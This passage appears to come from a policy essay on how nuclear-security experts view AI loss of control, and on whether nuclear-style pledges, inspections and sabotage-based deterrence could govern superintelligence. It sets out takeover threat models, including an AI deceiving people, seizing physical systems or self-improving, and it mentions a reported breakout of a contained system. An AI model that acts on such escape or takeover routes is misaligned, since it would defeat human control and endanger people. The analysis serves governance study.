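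A much larger group of 110 nuclear experts took part in a 2024 study by the same institute and Open Nuclear Network, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* Their median estimate was a 5% chance that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people by 2045. This forecast is about nuclear war, so it is little evidence of whether the same experts fear losing control of AI.

### RAND and the State Department's contractor

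Security analysts have also studied the question without asking experts for a probability. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Geist and Lohn, of the research organisation RAND, drew on workshops with nuclear-security and AI experts. Their main finding was that AI could undermine strategic stability by 2040 even if progress was modest, because it might expose hidden missile launchers or give leaders bad advice. Nuclear organisations still give these reasons. The final disaster in this analysis is a nuclear war started by humans.

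Seven years later, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) addressed the AI safety researchers' question in a RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They looked for a scenario in which AI would conclusively threaten human extinction, considering nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They thought it very unlikely that nuclear weapons could kill everyone, because people are numerous and widely scattered and the climatic effects would probably not be severe enough. Pathogens and powerful greenhouse gases seemed more capable of causing extinction, though each would be extremely hard to use on the necessary scale.

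An AI system would also need four things to carry out any of these plans: the goal of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and the ability to keep running without humans to maintain it. The researchers did not find a conclusive threat, but they couldn't rule one out. They expected most attempts to take long enough for people to notice and respond.

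This analysis is a useful check for anyone who moves quickly from "AI escapes" to "everyone dies", but it is limited to three routes to extinction, all of which humans already understand. An AI safety researcher would reply that a superintelligence might find another route, or might cause extinction while pursuing a different goal that humans stood in the way of. Humans could also survive and still lose control of the future. Still, the study shows that people in a traditional security institution have considered the argument on its merits.

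The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose work includes stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, commissioned a study that reached a far more alarming conclusion. Gladstone AI, the small company that did the study, spoke to more than 200 people in government, industry and AI laboratories. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) warned about the use of AI as a weapon and about loss of control, and said the worst outcome could be human extinction. It proposed a new regulator, limits on the computing power used to train models, and possible criminal penalties for publishing the inner workings of powerful models.

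The report's connection to nuclear security is weak. A nonproliferation bureau paid for the work, but the authors came from the AI field, and the report carried a notice that it did not represent the views of the department or the US government. Gregory Allen, an AI policy expert at a Washington think tank, told *Time* magazine that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed limit on computing power. The commission shows that some nonproliferation officials thought the question was worth funding in 2022, when the work began, but not that they accepted the report's answer.

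### The Rome Declaration

By July 2026 some nuclear experts were willing to endorse demands from AI safety. The Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), opposes self-improving AI that nobody can monitor and halt. It also calls on governments and companies to "enable coordinated slowdown" of frontier AI through shared mechanisms such as verification. It does not ask for a slowdown now, and neither does "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared less than two weeks later. One passage in the declaration lists "ungoverned AI" beside nuclear weapons among existential threats.

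Nuclear disarmament groups organised the meeting. The International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War initiated it together with an assembly of Nobel laureates devoted to the same cause. Pugwash, a scientists' organisation that has worked on nuclear disarmament since the 1950s, was an organising partner, according to its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). More than 200 participants endorsed the final text. According to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026), they included 30 laureates and laureate organisations and 20 leading figures in AI, among them people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Jason Pruet of OpenAI sat on a panel with Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment and Daryl Kimball.

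Clarke recalls that a similar assembly in Chicago a year earlier had asked states to talk more about AI's scientific, legal and military implications. The demand for control over self-improving systems goes much further. Daniel Holz, who chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, told the press conference in Rome that AI is "developing faster than humans can comprehend". Nothing in his board's January statement came as close to the worry about losing control.

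But the declaration is a poor guide to how many nuclear experts fear losing control of AI. The participants included religious leaders and laureates in medicine and economics, and the organisers invited the public to add their names afterwards. The declaration also calls for the elimination of nuclear weapons, so a disarmament campaigner could sign it for that reason alone, without thinking much about the sentence on self-improvement. A supporter of deterrence could hardly sign it, even if he was worried about superintelligence. The nuclear experts who signed therefore come from the part of the field that favours disarmament. The AI company staff who took part did not commit their employers to anything.

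Nuclear organisations' descriptions of the declaration suggest that their attention was on AI in nuclear weapon systems. The headline of IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) mentions AI only as a risk of "integration". APLN (2026), an Asia-Pacific network on nuclear disarmament and nonproliferation, summed up the declaration as a call for human control over nuclear decisions and for a treaty on AI in command systems. Kimball's speech from the first day, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), doesn't mention superintelligence or AI that improves itself. However, his topic was AI in nuclear weapon systems, so he had no particular reason to bring them up, and by September he was repeating the warning from "Pacing the Frontier".

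Some specialists at the same events disagreed with the wider demand. The day before the assembly opened, Pugwash brought together 20 experts in computer science, physics, law and other fields. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) records the conclusion that governance should focus on the weaponisation and application of AI "rather than attempting to regulate all AI development". Pugwash presents this as a range of views, not a consensus. Restricting uses of AI would leave a company free to automate its own research, which the declaration wants to restrict. Overlapping groups of people took these two positions within four days.

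Nikita Gryazin, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), accepts that the AI and nuclear races are connected but thinks they need different instruments. Most of his proposals concern hotlines, longer decision times and checks on nuclear command. He also cites the OpenAI breakout as a reason to keep AI tools away from nuclear functions they have no authority to touch. Much as an AI safety researcher would, he sees a system that its developer had failed to contain, and he worries about what it might reach.

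### The Future of Life Institute's role

The Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition on superintelligence, has sponsored much of this contact between the two professions. It supported the 2026 survey, and between 2022 and 2024 it helped to fund a dialogue among nuclear experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) describes the dialogue, in which the experts met in person four times, mainly to discuss AI in nuclear command and control.

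The institute then funded a roundtable of nuclear and AI specialists held in February 2025 by the Federation of American Scientists, a US organisation that works to reduce the number and spread of nuclear weapons. The federation's *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) covers the roundtable. In September 2025 the partners held a forum at the US Capitol, this time on human-level AI itself, which the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants at another roundtable in February 2026 discussed what the nuclear age could teach people who govern AI, and how AI might reduce nuclear dangers. The 18-month project ended in May.

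An advocacy group that pays for a survey may influence its questions and who hears about it, and may attract respondents who already share its concerns. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its authors alone are responsible for the analysis. The results give some support to that, since a majority put the chance of extinction below 1%, which a sponsor that simply wanted alarming figures would not have welcomed. Selection is probably a bigger problem, because the sample came from the survey team's own network and more than two thirds of the people invited may not have answered. The exact share is unclear because the team also recruited through participants.

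The roundtables are also self-selecting, since experts who accept an invitation to discuss AI and nuclear risk are more interested in the subject than colleagues who decline. A growing number of joint events can therefore look like a change of mind across the profession when a fairly small group is meeting repeatedly. The sponsorship doesn't explain all of the nuclear field's interest in AI, though. Singer lists the US Defense and Energy Departments and the Carnegie Corporation among the other funders of research on AI and nuclear war. Most of that money pays for work on the danger that nuclear experts already recognised. Unlike these funders, the Future of Life Institute also brought nuclear experts into discussions of AI that might escape human control.

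## Would nuclear-style pledges, inspections and deterrence work for AI?

Nuclear-style inspections could probably enforce a limit on the largest AI training runs if governments wanted one and prepared for it. They would be much less useful for judging what an AI system can do. The pledges governments have made so far concern AI in nuclear weapons and armed forces. None of them limits AI development, and nobody can check whether states are keeping them. Deterrence specialists and AI safety researchers have both objected to a more aggressive idea, that states should threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects.

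### Pledges to keep humans in control

The United States, Britain and France jointly pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They made the pledge at a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge to warnings and advice, where nuclear experts see the main danger.

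In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement brought in China but covers only that final decision. A month later the US Congress wrote a similar principle into Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. Under that policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the rule that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires positive human action. Because the policy is domestic, other countries have no right to check US compliance, and a later Congress could repeal it.

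The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025, when it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, although the first three had promised something very similar three years earlier. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. Nuclear powers seem willing to make this promise only when they write it themselves. A year later the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal at a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*.

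In Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". Neither government has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

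The Shenzhen understanding is about military AI in general, not the superintelligence that AI safety researchers fear. Bessent's words are easy to misread because he referred to "SI", short for super intelligence, as quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). The White House had said in September that the two leaders would use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

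Checking any of these promises would require a state to show its rivals the software in its nuclear command system, which none has offered to do. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, noted in a November 2026 paper that governments find it relatively easy to disavow a machine that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The incident channel comes closest to addressing loss of control. One government could use it to warn the other about an escaped system, but it would not stop a company from building a system that could escape.

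### How nuclear inspections work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has much stronger tools. Under the NPT, all but five of the member states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the agency checks that they aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the process. A state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then compare the operator's accounts with their own measurements. If a plant's records show that it received 100 kilograms of plutonium and shipped out 60, the inspectors should find 40. Cameras record the material between visits, and inspectors check that the building matches its declared design.

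This works well at declared sites. Baker found no known case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards, and no state has acquired a nuclear weapon while belonging to the NPT. North Korea withdrew first. The safeguards' great weakness was in detecting secret sites. Iraq came close to building a bomb in the 1980s and early 1990s, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. The outside world found out only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that the safeguards of the time failed to reveal.

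After Iraq, the agency and its members drew up Additional Protocols, which make it much easier for inspectors to visit a suspect site and test it for traces of uranium. The agency still relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services. For 2021, it reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with these protocols had undeclared material or activities. The protocols have had no known major failure, but few states have tested them.

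### The case for and against an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed that an international authority modelled on the IAEA oversee the development of superintelligence. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts his support but predicts that a patchwork of institutions will emerge instead.

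Many nonproliferation specialists were unconvinced. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that the two technologies are too different. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center raised a more basic problem in his Bulletin article *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). States built nuclear safeguards because they agreed that the threat was real, he argued, but nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. He considered the case unproven but did not dismiss the danger, and he wanted researchers to keep looking for such paths. Concern has grown a good deal since then, but the low extinction estimates in the 2026 survey of US security professionals suggest that there is still no consensus that the threat is real.

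Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the fullest case against applying the nuclear model to AI in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology, so restricting it would sacrifice more benefits. AI also has no essential ingredient that suppliers can withhold, as they can plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken advanced ones to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Lastly, AI becomes more useful gradually, without a clear threshold like acquiring a nuclear weapon.

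Horowitz and Kahn also doubt part of the risk, since they call superintelligence "an ambiguous and unproven concept". Only their third objection depends on that doubt, because they concede that superintelligence might give whoever builds it a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons. Someone certain that superintelligence would kill everyone could still accept the first two objections and agree that AI is hard to restrict.

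Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks the comparison with chips is better than its critics allow. He notes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that the world has nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and one ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines TSMC needs. Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to fade. If they are right, governments that want to track chips have a reason to start soon. Brundage concedes that the IAEA model has a different limit, since Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone disputed the agency's main findings about the country.

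### What AI inspectors would have to check

Inspectors would start with the chips, which are physical objects they can count, like fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction). Baker sketches a chip accounting system, modelled on the nuclear one, with at least three layers of defence against cheating. He roughly estimates that inspections would cost about the same as those states already accept for nonproliferation, or less. However, better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips every year, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is no more dangerous than it was in 1945, so any limit based on computing power would have to keep tightening.

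The same data centre could answer customers' questions or train a dangerous model, just as the same enrichment plant could produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but a chip keeps no comparable trace of the calculations it has run. Baker therefore suggests building a tamper-evident log into advanced chips, which would let inspectors verify how a company had used them without seeing its secrets. He thinks this may be feasible with more research.

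AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) accepts that a determined state could still defeat such technology, perhaps by faking a chip's workload, but argues that governments needn't wait for it. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could read code, staff messages and computing records but not change them. They could look for forbidden research, including recursive self-improvement. To catch hidden projects, governments would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips that companies declare, and use satellites and electricity data to search for unexplained data centres.

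The proposal's supporters point out that American and Russian inspectors used to enter each other's bases and count warheads. Baker describes how both countries put soft covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning how they worked. The comparison with AI is weaker than it sounds, because an inspector who reads a company's code learns a great deal about how its AI works. The supporters reply that China and the United States could steal most of these secrets anyway. That may be true, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that is spending heavily to prevent theft to let inspectors in.

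Model capabilities are the hardest thing to inspect. Inspectors under the main US–Russian missile treaties mostly counted things and measured their length, but there is no such unit for what an AI system can do. Baker suggests, as an example of a possible rule, that developers must stop training a model once its offensive cyber skills reach a set level on an objective test. But a test covers only the skills its designers thought of, and a developer can improve a model after inspectors have tested it. Deleting a model is also harder to verify than scrapping a missile, because a country can show its rival the wreckage, while a developer can't prove that it kept no copy.

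Baker finds hope in how nuclear inspections grew. The IAEA began with research reactors, then moved on to all declared facilities, and only later looked for secret ones. The first US–Soviet arms treaties relied on satellites because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. He recommends starting with a modest system for AI that officials can strengthen without negotiating a new treaty. But governments adopted the strongest nuclear safeguards only after Iraq nearly succeeded in building a bomb. People who fear losing control of AI will find this history less reassuring than Baker does, because they think humanity might not get a chance to recover from the first serious failure with superintelligence.

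### When states accept limits

In a 2022 paper on why some attempts at arms control succeed, Paul Scharre of CNAS and Megan Lamberth concluded that states must find a limit desirable, which depends on how horrifying a weapon seems compared with its military value. The limit must also be feasible, with a clear rule, some way to verify compliance and not too many countries whose agreement is essential. A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons meets these conditions well, except for verification, because most states have little desire to let machines do this anyway. A limit on frontier AI would need the agreement of only a few countries, but they would have to give up something of enormous military and economic value. It would also be hard to draw the line between permitted and forbidden research.

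Scharre also shows that an expert can doubt the nuclear analogy and still take the danger seriously. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military competition in AI was not an arms race in the traditional sense. It still warned that countries that believed they were in one might cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems, and that humans might lose control. His colleagues at CNAS include future misalignment and loss of control among the risks they study in the *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* project, along with cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear stability. However, the project's research agenda does not indicate how likely CNAS thinks those outcomes are.

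Perry World House sees the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons as one of the better prospects for new agreements. It starts from the weak state of nuclear arms control, the system some hope to copy for AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and that year's NPT review conference ended without consensus. But worry about military AI has created some political momentum, which Perry World House hopes to use to reduce nuclear risks. It thinks people exaggerate the problem of AI's rapid progress, because armed forces adopt technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. That argument is reasonable for armed forces, but it doesn't apply to recursive self-improvement, which would take place inside a company and wouldn't depend on military adoption.

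Some people in arms control want to act earlier. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents an initiative for governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices constrain them. Baker's advice on inspections is similar. The Rome Declaration called for shared verification in the same month.

AI safety researchers have gone on to propose specific terms. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI until developers can proceed without risking catastrophe. Under a plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China would instead agree to a "verified slowdown", spreading what might otherwise be a single year of progress over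 perhaps a decade.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Without an agreement, states might try to restrain each other by force. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

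The paper *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other country, and a country that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore act before either happened. They could corrupt a training run through a cyberattack, block the supply of chips or, in the extreme case, bomb a data centre. If every government expected this, none would risk an all-out attempt to build superintelligence first. To make these threats more predictable, states would discuss their red lines, agree on steps of escalation and keep data centres away from cities.

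Michael Mazarr, a deterrence specialist at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related sites, and that neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that AI development is easy to disrupt, because data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, laboratories have poor security, and the chip supply chain has few suppliers. They argue that a saboteur could cause a long delay without destroying everything.

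In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also questioned whether a credible threat would work. A government loses its project whether it gives it up or presses on and has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this weakness, because the attacker stands to lose its cities. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful if it steered a rival towards safer methods or forced it to spend heavily on protection. This is a more modest aim than preventing the attempt, though they believe most states would back down in practice.

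Red lines for AI would also be hard to set. Mazarr sees no obvious point at which an attack would be justified, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps. AI safety researchers have made the same objection. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the institute where Nate Soares works, describes the red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at recursive self-improvement without human researchers. They add that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness, since the United States has never defined exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. But outsiders would easily notice a cyberattack that shut down a power grid, while they might not notice when the last human researcher left a company's automated project.

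That makes detection crucial. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would find it harder to follow a rival's progress than the proposal assumes. David Abecassis of MIRI fears that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja think months or years are more likely. They also want states to supplement spying with inspections and other verification measures. If MAIM depends on those, it would face the same problems as an "IAEA for AI", although the threat of sabotage might give governments a stronger motive to solve them.

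Mazarr worries most about escalation. He argues that Cold War deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the accepted way to enforce the rules, based on uncertain intelligence about a rival's computers. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But in November 2026 Perry World House judged that American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate the programme away had not yet succeeded. China could also hit back much harder than Iran.

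Mazarr still takes AI risk seriously. He expects advanced AI to cause a series of dangerous incidents, some of them through loss of control, and thinks the first could come within months. As an alternative, he proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects while they protect their infrastructure, watch for escaped systems and work on alignment. In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience and do not try to restrict the pace of AI development.

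The dispute between Mazarr and Hendrycks depends largely on how fast AI improves. If progress is gradual and uneven, as Mazarr expects, governments can learn from early incidents and repair their defences. In that case, threats of sabotage would add danger for little benefit. If automated research produces a sudden leap, those defences would have to hold against a system far more capable than the people who built them.
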